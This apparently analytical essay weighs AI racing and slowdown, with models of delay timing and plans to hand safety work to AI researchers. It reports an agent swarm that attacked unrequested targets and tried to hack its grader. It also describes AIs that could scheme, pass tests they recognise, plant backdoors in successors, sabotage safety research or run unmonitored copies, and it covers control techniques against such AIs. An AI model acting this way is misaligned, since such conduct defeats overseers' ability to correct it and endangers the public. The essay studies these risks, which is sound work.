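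The figures on malicious requests are a weak reply to them. Training a model to refuse such requests makes it harder to misuse, but doesn't show that a company could control a superintelligence with aims of its own. Carefulness has not prevented misaligned behaviour in current systems, either. Amodei describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

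He instead sees today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and concludes that a developer who takes the time to study them can make the next ones safer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that solving a problem like this normally takes a lot of trial and error, but they think a superintelligence leaves no room for error. The dispute is mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for a much stronger one. If they do, a careful builder has better odds of avoiding catastrophe, but that may not be enough to justify racing. A builder who cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 80% would be safer than its rivals, but the sensible policy would still be to stop every builder.

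### A race with numbers

A simple game shows how the size of the risk changes the case for racing. Two countries each choose to race or hold back:

- If both hold back, they build superintelligence slowly and each gets 60 points.
- A country that wins and keeps control of its AI gets 100 points, and its rival gets 0.
- If the winner loses control, both countries get −100.

If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner loses control with probability *p*. A country that races alone has time to be careful, so it loses control with probability *p*/2. The table shows one country's expected points.

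| Rival's choice | Own choice | *p* = 10% | *p* = 45% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Race | 90 | 55 | 20 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Race | 35 | −17.5 | −70 |
| Race | Hold back | −5 | −22.5 | −40 |

If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100 − 100*p* and holding back is worth 60, so racing is better only when *p* is below 40%. If the rival races, racing is worth 50 − 150*p* and holding back is worth −50*p*, so racing is better only when *p* is below 50%.

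When the risk is below 40%, each country does better by racing, whether or not the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both race, and at a risk of 10% each gets 35 points instead of the 60 they could have had. Between 40% and 50%, each country does better by matching the other's choice, so a credible promise to hold back would be enough to keep both from racing. Above 50%, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because a rival with no competition at least has time to be careful. If both race anyway, they get the worst result in the table.

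The thresholds depend on the points, particularly those given to losing the race. Suppose a government considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control of AI and gives both −100. Holding back against a racer then guarantees −100, so racing is better unless it is certain to end in loss of control. Rendall and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear officials will reason this way. If the choice seems to be "risk omnicide or lose", some governments might take the gamble.

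Each player also acts on its own estimate of *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 100%, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", so they could accept the same table and still give opposite advice. A government that puts the risk at 10% will race no matter how high its rival's estimate is.

Both countries in the game lose if either loses control of its AI, so at any level of risk each has a reason to share whatever it learns about alignment with its rival. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can do this without having the most powerful AI, although it may need fairly advanced models to learn anything worth sharing.

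### Does anyone spend the lead?

A developer with a twelve-month lead gains extra time for safety only if it slows down, and each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. It could devote nine months to alignment, for instance, and still finish three months ahead. If it keeps training at full speed, it reaches the danger a year before its rival.

The example above assumed that a country racing alone would use its lead to slow down, halving its risk. If it never slows down, the risk stays at *p*. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 100 − 200*p*, which falls below 60 once *p* exceeds 20%, so mutual restraint becomes attractive at half the previous level of risk. But holding back alone no longer makes the rival any safer, so if the rival is racing, a country does better to race too at any risk below 100%.

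The American lead over China also looks short compared with the extra time developers want. Amodei thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but most of the estimates above put China four to eight months behind. American companies could therefore use up the entire lead and still gain less than a year. They would also all have to slow down together, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind an American competitor first.

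Critics doubt that leaders will ever use their lead to slow down. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an essay that Amodei published earlier in 2026, complains that he "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. The AI Futures Project likewise expects that the leader will not slow down alone. A leader can always find a reason to put off slowing down, because it seems too dangerous when the rival is close, and the lead is valuable for other purposes when the rival is far behind. In the optimistic scenario in Anthropic's paper, America is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and "the lead is growing", so on balance nobody is using it to slow down. The paper values such a lead because it gives democracies influence over Chinese safety practices and breathing room to set rules.

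Amodei replies in his November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argues that it was right to wait when people first proposed a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compares studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria. On this view, a developer should save its lead until the models are informative and the danger is near, and he thinks both are now true.

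This is a reasonable answer for 2023, but a developer could give it again next year, when models will be even more informative. Critics would find it more convincing if developers said in advance what would make them slow down, and by how much. Amodei himself prefers coordinated pacing, which he believes would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies could then keep their leads, provided that their rivals agreed to slow down too.

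## What does delay cost, and what does it buy?

If the leading developers slowed down together, they would gain time for safety research. Meanwhile, people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, other dangers would continue, and computing power would accumulate. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends partly on facts nobody knows, such as how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and partly on whether we count only people now alive.

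### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as a reason to build superintelligence fairly soon, which surprised readers who knew him for warning about extinction. Amodei feels the same urgency. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

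Delay would not cause all of these deaths. New treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach people all over the world, so Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates. He grants that if weaker AI or ordinary medicine produced effective anti-ageing treatments, people could wait much longer for superintelligence.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to existential risks from sources other than AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) focuses mainly on future technologies such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which an aligned superintelligence could help make safe. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of an existential catastrophe if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

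Kokotajlo described another risk of delay on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If countries agree to stop just before recursive self-improvement while chip factories keep running, and the agreement later collapses, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. AI would then improve even faster than if nobody had stopped. If the agreement does collapse, he would like governments to destroy any data centres built since it was made.

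The same growth in computing power could instead make a delay safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a laboratory that normally spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable, and whose total computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power and put the three-eighths this frees into safety. This works only if something stops the laboratory from using the surplus to go faster.

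Even a short pause could do harm if it is badly designed. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it exempts national security, the work may move to the military. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its own lead to pause and take precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

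### A simple model of the best delay

Suppose that things go well only if the world survives the wait and the AI then turns out to be aligned. Let *h* be the chance of an outside catastrophe each year, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an AI built after *t* years of delay is misaligned. The chance of a good outcome is then:

(1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *p*(*t*))

The first factor shrinks as people wait and the second grows. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives that in models like this one, people should keep waiting as long as another year would raise the chance of an aligned AI by a larger percentage than that year's outside risk.

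For example, let *p*(*t*) = 0.5e^(−*t*/5). An AI built today then has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and the risk falls by 18% with each year of delay. If *h* is 1%, the best delay is about 11.7 years, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 85%. If *h* is 10%, the best delay is only about 1.9 years, which raises it to 54%. Waiting ten years instead would lower it to 33%.

The speed of safety progress matters as much as the outside risk. The next table keeps the initial risk at 50% and changes only how fast safety progress reduces it.

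| Yearly fall in the risk of misalignment | Best delay at *h* = 1% | Best delay at *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3.9 years (95% success) | 1.7 years (76%) |
| 18% | 11.7 years (85%) | 1.9 years (54%) |
| 5% | 21.9 years (67%) | None (50%) |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p*(*t*) or *h*, and the practical dispute about delay is largely about their values. The model also assumes that the outside risk stays constant and that an aligned superintelligence ends it.

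The right value of *h* depends on who is choosing. A company must count the risk that a careless rival builds a misaligned AI first, so it may face a high *h* and have good reason to hurry. Governments that could stop every builder would remove that risk and could wait much longer. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is could therefore give opposite advice if one is advising a company and the other a group of governments.

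Binder points out a similar problem with self-interest. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. If humanity faces an outside risk of 0.1% a year, it should deploy a superintelligence once the chance of disaster has fallen to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would deploy at about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, because it might lower the risk enough for such a government to deploy while AI is still too dangerous for everyone else.

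### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest remaining lives. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, which means when *x* is below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the acceptable risk would be 33%. He compares the launch to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

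A patient might also do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, so Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. Each year of waiting costs an average person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people now alive do best by launching at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the results, including these:

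| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, most people now alive would die before the risk had fallen much.

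Bostrom adds several complications that change the delays, but the pattern still holds. In one version, people care less about the distant future, expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, and value each extra year a little less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

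He also drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects a burst of progress once a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause once the system is ready is 1.3 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

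In the last version, developers can test the system during the pause and launch sooner if it passes. This version assumes that a system with, for example, a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. That is optimistic if the danger is scheming, because a scheming AI that recognised the tests could pass every one, and the developer would become more confident without having reduced the risk.

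### Whose lives count?

The same simple model gives much longer delays if future generations count. For someone alive today, the main yearly risk of waiting is ordinary death, at about 2.5%. For someone who cares about everyone who might ever live, ordinary deaths matter much less, because new generations replace the old. The main risk of waiting is then a catastrophe that ends humanity, which Binder puts at 0.1% a year in an example. If the risk of misalignment starts at 50% and falls by 18% a year, the best delay is about 7.5 years when the yearly risk of waiting is 2.5%, and 23 years when it is 0.1%.

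The gap is even larger when safety progress is slow. If the same initial risk fell by only 1% a year, people who cared only about the living should launch immediately, while people who cared mainly about humanity's survival should wait about 170 years, by which time everyone alive today would be dead.

Counting future generations, Bostrom himself estimated in 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a tiny improvement in safety would justify a year's delay even if the delay caused all 62 million deaths that occur in a year. The argument assumes that the delay reduces the risk from AI by at least as much as it increases other risks.

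Bostrom's new paper explicitly leaves the question of future generations to later work, which he admits "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses him of using this caveat to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Haggstrom had objected in a 2016 book to the idea of politicians taking Bostrom's figures about the far future literally, and this paper worries him even more. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

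Many commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar objections. Jan Kulveit argued that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of healthy life leaves these wishes out. Another commenter thought the paper's ethical assumptions predetermined its answer, and that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

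Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this ethical view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and worth studying separately. He also said that governments act more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but as the second commenter answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A voter who gave even modest weight to humanity's survival would want to wait longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

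The paper also supports speed less than either side tends to assume. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should want to wait more than nine years, even if they care only about people now alive. That is far longer than any AI company has proposed. At the same initial risk, launching immediately is the best choice only if safety research makes hardly any progress.

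### How much time does alignment need?

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, mainly because researchers can learn so much from today's models. He also thinks time is running out, and warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei says less about why a year or two would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

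Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. When his interviewer asked why companies couldn't simply fix each problem as it appeared, he gave several reasons:

- **Hidden failures.** If an AI is scheming, developers can't count on seeing the failure in time to correct it.
- **Restarts.** Developers may go through several fundamentally different designs on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs. They will probably have to stop and start again more than once.
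- **Safety costs time.** A safe car costs more because it needs seat belts and airbags. An aligned AI may likewise need extra computing power or longer training, so he doubts that anyone can build one at maximum speed.

He also finds it absurd to expect anyone to solve such a deep problem in three months, when most things take longer. If only humans did the research, he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough. But a billion aligned AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking a hundred times faster, could plausibly finish in a few years. That shorter estimate depends on making the first AI researchers trustworthy, which is itself part of the problem. Overall, he expects people to fail to solve alignment in time.

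Amodei and Kokotajlo have slightly different goals. Reducing a risk greatly is easier than making it very small. In the simple model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 18% a year, two years of delay reduce it to 34%. Reducing it to 5% takes 11.5 years, and to 1% nearly 20. Both men could accept this model and be right about how much time their own goal needs.

But Amodei has also written that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees. He does not think companies are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that very small risk requires "many years of slowdown".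 Since a slowdown that long would far outlast the American lead over China, he thinks it will probably have to be international.

Gan's model shows the conditions under which Amodei would be right. It uses the AI Futures Project's own assumption that a full-speed takeoff, from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts, would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a regulator allows up to 12 months of delay. The laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original path while continuing the research with any spare computing power. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

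In this scenario, the laboratory has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous per month to stay under the regulator's risk limit. That means halving the danger nearly six times, and Gan assumes that each halving takes just under three months when all the computing power goes to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory can't meet both the risk limit and the deadline. A one-year delay could therefore be extremely valuable or far too short, depending on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which Gan says nobody has measured.

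The hidden failures Kokotajlo describes make that number hard to measure even in principle. Researchers can count how often a model cheats on tests before and after they change its training, but the count could fall because the model has become more honest or because it has become better at hiding its cheating. Gan's model also assumes that knowledge gained from one AI model protects against more capable ones. If that knowledge stops working when the design changes, the regulator can promise the same result only by assuming that safety research is more productive.

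### What would current slowing measures buy?

Amodei's latest proposals would slow AI by much less than a year. He wants a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, and it is also delaying its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Lifland reports how far each measure would push back dangerous AI in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

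| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumes that the 14-day period applies throughout the takeoff. He generously assumes that the longer period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

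The pretraining delay does so little because the rest of the company's research continues. A waiting period, by contrast, makes researchers rely on older and weaker AI assistants. As AI does more of the research, using a model that is two months out of date slows progress more, which is probably why the delay to the later milestone is longer than the waiting period.

In the simple model, with an outside risk of 1% a year and a misalignment risk that falls by 18% a year, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months raises the chance of success from 50% to about 53% or 54%. That would be a large benefit with a small downside, but the delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei himself hopes for. His proposal would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, and Lifland recommends a longer one.

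## How is a handover supposed to be made safe?

A few extra months only help a developer that knows how to use them. Greenblatt has the most detailed plan for that time. In February 2026, he explained in Redwood Research's proposal how people could defer to AIs more safely. He and Larsen then wrote an alignment roadmap for AI companies to accompany the *AI 2040* scenario.

They call the roadmap a very rough draft, written for a bad situation. Greenblatt sorts situations into Plans A to E, according to how hard people are trying to reduce the risk. In Plan A, the United States and China agree on the slowdown described in *AI 2040*. In Plan C, which the roadmap covers, there is no such deal, but the leading company will give up several months of progress for safety. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the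 chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with Plan C somewhere in between.

### From preparation to handover

Under the plan, the company starts preparing while AIs are too weak to be a major danger, and continues until its AIs roughly triple the labour going into AI research. By then they can speed up safety work, but a scheming AI could also do serious damage. So the company uses "control" techniques, restricting and monitoring the AIs so tightly that they couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried.

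Greenblatt and Larsen's greatest fear at this stage is that AIs will plant backdoors in their successors, because the values of later models matter more than anything else. Their second is that AIs will sabotage safety research, which could lead the company to trust an AI it should have rejected. An AI could do both more easily if it managed to run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers, so preventing that is a priority.

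When the AIs reach the minimum handover level, the company pauses to make them trustworthy and improve the skills they will need. It hands over control while some of its lead remains for the AIs to use. The AIs then do nearly all the work of building successors, managing outside risks and deciding strategy.

Pausing this late is risky because the company must first get through a period in which its AIs are already dangerous. But stronger AIs do more safety research per month, and researchers can study the systems they intend to rely on. Greenblatt still expects safety to lag. He estimates that while AIs go from making AI research three times as fast to making it fifteen times as fast, safety research will go only about three times as fast on average.

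A company should slow down sooner if, for example, its control techniques are failing or it has an unusually large lead. A company with poor security might also lose little by slowing down early if its foreign rivals progress mainly by stealing its models and methods.

Finding the right moment to pause could be hard. Larsen is 80% confident that AIs at the minimum handover level would speed up AI research by between 5 and 100 times. A company could therefore pass the level without noticing, or stop well short of it and use up its lead on AIs that could never do the job.

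### Who would still decide what?

Greenblatt imagines giving the AIs a very broad instruction, such as to "figure out what we should do to retain human control of the future" and then do it. The AIs would be corrigible to a group of people or a human institution, perhaps part of the American government. They would also tell that group or institution the truth and stop other AIs from manipulating it.

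He prefers this to an AI that pursues good outcomes directly, because people could still change their minds. People would keep the long-run decisions about values, and the AIs' job would be to get humanity safely to the point where it can make them without rushing.

Keeping the two kinds of work apart may be hard. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies the government while a rival company's AI, which the first AI believes is scheming against humanity, uses superhuman powers of persuasion. Someone would have to decide how persuasive the first AI may be, and whether it should commit a crime if that would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover. These are questions of value, and they could come up within weeks of the handover. The AIs could ask people to decide, but they would work so much faster than people that consulting them often would slow the AIs down a lot.

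### Why hand over to weaker AIs?

Greenblatt would hand control to an AI only slightly above the minimum level needed, and no smarter than the best human experts, rather than wait for the wisest possible one. He thinks more capable AIs are more likely to scheme. People can also judge a weaker AI's work on any given task more easily, so they have a better chance of training it to make an honest effort. And a company can keep weaker AIs under control for longer while it decides whether to trust them.

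A stronger AI would work faster after a handover, but Greenblatt doubts that it matters much whether AIs work 20 or 500 times faster than a person. People will need at least a few months to make the handover safe, and he thinks this preparation will delay the company more than using slower AIs afterwards would.

That depends on how much work remains. A task that would take people ten years would take AIs six months at 20 times human speed, but only about a week at 500 times. If a rival is a few months behind, that difference could be decisive. Greenblatt allows for an exception if the first AIs must improve themselves through a long, slow process, but he considers that unlikely. He also points out that the first AIs could investigate whether to hand over to faster ones, and could spend far more time on the question than people can.

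A more serious problem is that AIs at the minimum level might still be very powerful. Safety strategy offers little data to learn from, so AIs may need to match top human experts at learning from a few examples. An AI that could do this could also study far more material than any person reads in a lifetime, and might soon be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that AIs can manage without this ability, but he isn't confident, and says the possibility that they can't makes deference look "substantially less attractive" compared with other options.

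He still wants companies to plan to hand control to AIs early, partly because he distrusts their incentives. Letting AIs run things sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, so a company may keep training more powerful models while postponing the handover, and cite safety as its reason. It would then take on most of the risk of relying on AI without having prepared for it.

### What must the AIs be good at?

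The hardest part of the job is work that people can't check. The AIs must do research in areas where even the right questions are unclear, anticipate dangers nobody has seen, and make strategic decisions whose results may not be known for years. They must also decide when to make their successors more capable and when to stop and work on alignment.

Greenblatt is aiming for AIs that match the best human experts at safety research and at judging what to do. He would be fairly satisfied with results as good as those a diverse group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers" would have produced. The AIs would have to sustain this standard across thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, which he imagines running at 50 times human speed for months, so that each does a decade or two of work. In that time they could drift from their original aims, or talk one another into delusions with nobody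 outside to correct them.

Commercial pressure will solve part of this problem. Customers complain when an AI ignores instructions, and a company that wants AIs to run its own research will fix whatever visibly slows them down. But customers seldom learn whether an AI has good judgement about questions that take years to settle, and a scheming AI may please them more than an honest one would.

Critics ask whose judgement the AIs should match, given that the experts disagree so much. Greenblatt thinks the judgement of Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Kokotajlo or Soares would probably be good enough. He thinks poor choices might make the work several times slower, but not much more dangerous, if the AIs had a moderate amount of time. The AIs could also pursue several research directions at once and use the evidence to settle some of the disagreements.

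This argument is more convincing about research than about strategy, because it's easy enough to try both research programmes, but a company can't both stop and continue. Kaplan co-founded a company that builds frontier AI, and Soares wants everyone to stop. An AI with Soares's judgement might advise its developer to shut down the project, while one with Kaplan's might advise it to continue carefully.

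The company might not take the AI's advice. Greenblatt describes leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. They might tell even a wise AI to proceed at nearly full speed. An honest AI might also tell employees that their company has been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the AI not to be so honest.

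### Testing work that nobody can check

Since people can't judge the AIs' real work directly, Greenblatt proposes testing them on substitutes:

- **Known results.** Researchers could remove part of a field such as string theory from the training data and see whether the AIs rediscover it.
- **Unpublished research.** MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another safety organisation, have private work that AIs could try to reproduce or improve.
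- **Forecasting.** Researchers could ask an AI that has never practised forecasting to predict events as well as it can, and then see whether it makes good use of its resources.
- **Worse supervision.** They could deliberately train some AIs with less careful human feedback. If those AIs behave much worse on difficult tasks, the method probably depends too much on people catching mistakes.

The last of these matters most for the handover because it shows how far good behaviour extends beyond what people can supervise. Greenblatt would ideally like a graph of how alignment changes as tasks become longer and harder to check, so that researchers could extrapolate to the work being handed over, though he doubts the measurements will be that tidy.

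Long tests before a handover are feasible. If the AIs will work for five months after the handover, a one-month trial is a fifth as long and, at 50 times human speed, amounts to about four years of work by each copy. But people might then need years to judge the results, and a trial can't safely include the most important tasks, such as building a more powerful AI.

Greenblatt expects these tests to help improve the AIs, but not to provide "high levels of assurance". His plan's schedule allows a few months for testing. He thinks testing that quickly will probably be "a huge mess", and that it would be much easier with a few years.

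### The basin of good deference

The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they can improve their successors. Greenblatt says that an AI is in a "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation more so. Small errors would then tend to shrink with each generation.

The idea grew out of an earlier one, that an AI that wants people to be able to correct it (a corrigible AI) should help them find and fix its flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility. Greenblatt adds that the AI also needs wisdom and competence, because a perfectly obedient AI could still build a dangerous successor by mistake. People could make up for some weaknesses at first. For instance, if the AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AIs was ready.

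He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into. If it didn't exist, people could still use AIs for many other things but could not rely on them to keep their successors trustworthy. People would then need another solution, such as a pause of several decades.

Staying in the basin also takes effort that could go into making AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this effort the "deference-goodness tax". At a tax of 50%, AIs that would need six months to reach the next level of capability must spend three more months keeping that level trustworthy. If a rival skips this work and otherwise progresses at the same speed, the leader loses three months of its lead. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or could exceed 1,000%, and hopes it will eventually fall as AI labour becomes abundant.

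The AIs could extend their lead by negotiating with rivals, sabotaging them, or persuading governments to slow everyone down, so they don't need all of it at the start. They could also give away safety techniques that make rivals less dangerous. Assuming the AIs can use such measures, Greenblatt estimates that those with a good start have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with only about a month of lead.

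The question mark is his, and he doesn't derive the number. The number also doesn't measure the chance of getting a good start, which is the aim of most of the plan. A month at 50 times human speed gives each copy about four years of work. That could be plenty if more thinking can solve the remaining problems, but it would help less if they require slow experiments on scarce chips.

The company must also decide how much of its lead to use preparing the AIs before the handover and how much to leave for the AIs to use afterward. Greenblatt would use most of it before the handover, because people work more slowly than the AIs.

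### Three ways to pass the task on

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, also wants his profession to concentrate on replacing itself safely. He distinguishes three ways to pass the remaining work to AI:

- **One-time handover.** People build an AI that completes the whole task of making a safe superintelligence.
- **Iterated handover.** They build an AI that makes a somewhat more capable successor and passes the task on to it.
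- **An adviser.** They build an AI and ask it whether they should trust it with either of these tasks. It may run experiments before it answers.

He compares these to a chief executive hiring a project manager, hiring a recruiter to find one, or asking a trusted friend whether the friend would be right for the job. Developers could combine these approaches. Greenblatt's plan relies mainly on iteration, but he would also let the AIs argue that deferring to them is safe, and give the argument less weight because they might be lying.

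Clymer would hand over control when the AIs are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the task requires. He doesn't require the remaining risk to be low, because human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets, and they may be unable to keep up with the AIs. This test is a sensible way to choose between continuing with human overseers and continuing with AIs in their place. But AIs could pass it when both options are terrible, so it can't be used to decide whether a developer should continue at all.

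In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a September 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Clymer explains how one generation of AI could train a more capable one. If people can trust an AI with research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, many copies of it could together grade the work of a new AI attempting 24-month projects. The copies could also give the new AI forecasting questions about past events, whose answers they know but have kept out of its training data. The new AI would then train its own successor.

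Yudkowsky compared the scheme to putting people with an IQ of 60 in charge of people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison, except that each generation would create the next rather than control it. Each would therefore have to make its successor trustworthy and could not depend on restraints.

### Does the chain hold?

A long chain needs very reliable links. One reader of Clymer's reply pointed out that if alignment has, say, a 98% chance of surviving each step, the chance for the whole chain follows by simple multiplication:

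| Chance that a generation preserves alignment | Chance that 10 generations do | Chance that 50 do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Nobody knows how many generations it would take to reach safety, but if it took ten, Greenblatt's estimate of more than 90% would imply that each generation is about 99% reliable.

The multiplication assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that no later generation repairs the damage. To reject its result, supporters of the basin have to show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of going wrong, but the next one finds and repairs four out of five failures. Only 1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of success over ten generations rises from 60% to about 90%. If there are no repairs but the risk starts at 5% and halves with every generation,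 the chance of success is also about 90%, however many generations there are. But if the risk starts at 5% and grows by a fifth each time, the chance of success over ten generations is only 24%.

Clymer argues that the risk won't grow, because no generation has to align anything vastly smarter than itself, and as AIs become harder to supervise, the AIs supervising them become more capable too. He would also make the members of each generation differ from one another, because identical copies might all fall for the same bad argument, while a varied group could notice when some of its members went wrong.

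The reader who did the multiplication expects each level of capability to bring a new kind of problem. A technique that stops an AI from inventing facts may not stop it from flattering people, and the good behavior of an accounting AI that never breaks the rules is weak evidence about how an AI that could build a power station around a star would behave. He compares this to computer security, where programmers keep fixing holes but new features create others. On this view, experience with the last generation helps less than Clymer expects, and the risk could stay constant or even rise.

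Repair also works only for some failures. An AI that has picked up a bias, or that reasons badly about an unfamiliar subject, may want to find the problem and fix it. A schemer would hide its aims and try to pass them on to its successor. No later generation would want to undo that unless some honest AIs remained to notice it. The basin can make honest mistakes less harmful, but the company still has to keep schemers out of the chain of successors.

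### What if the failures stay hidden?

Greenblatt mostly assumes in his post that developers have dealt with scheming separately. He worries more about AIs' competence and effort, but he thinks that for a careful company with a months-long lead, most of the remaining risk would come from schemers. Such a company could fix the problems it noticed, so only undetected ones would remain.

The roadmap's main proposal is to study artificial examples. Researchers would build models with known hidden faults, try different ways of removing them, and hope the successful methods also work on real schemers. One such model expresses conservative political opinions only when it is confident it is talking to a conservative. Like a schemer, it behaves differently depending on who it thinks is present, though it isn't plotting anything. Greenblatt and Larsen would also like to keep AIs' reasoning readable,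 so that an AI could not plan a deception without leaving a trace.

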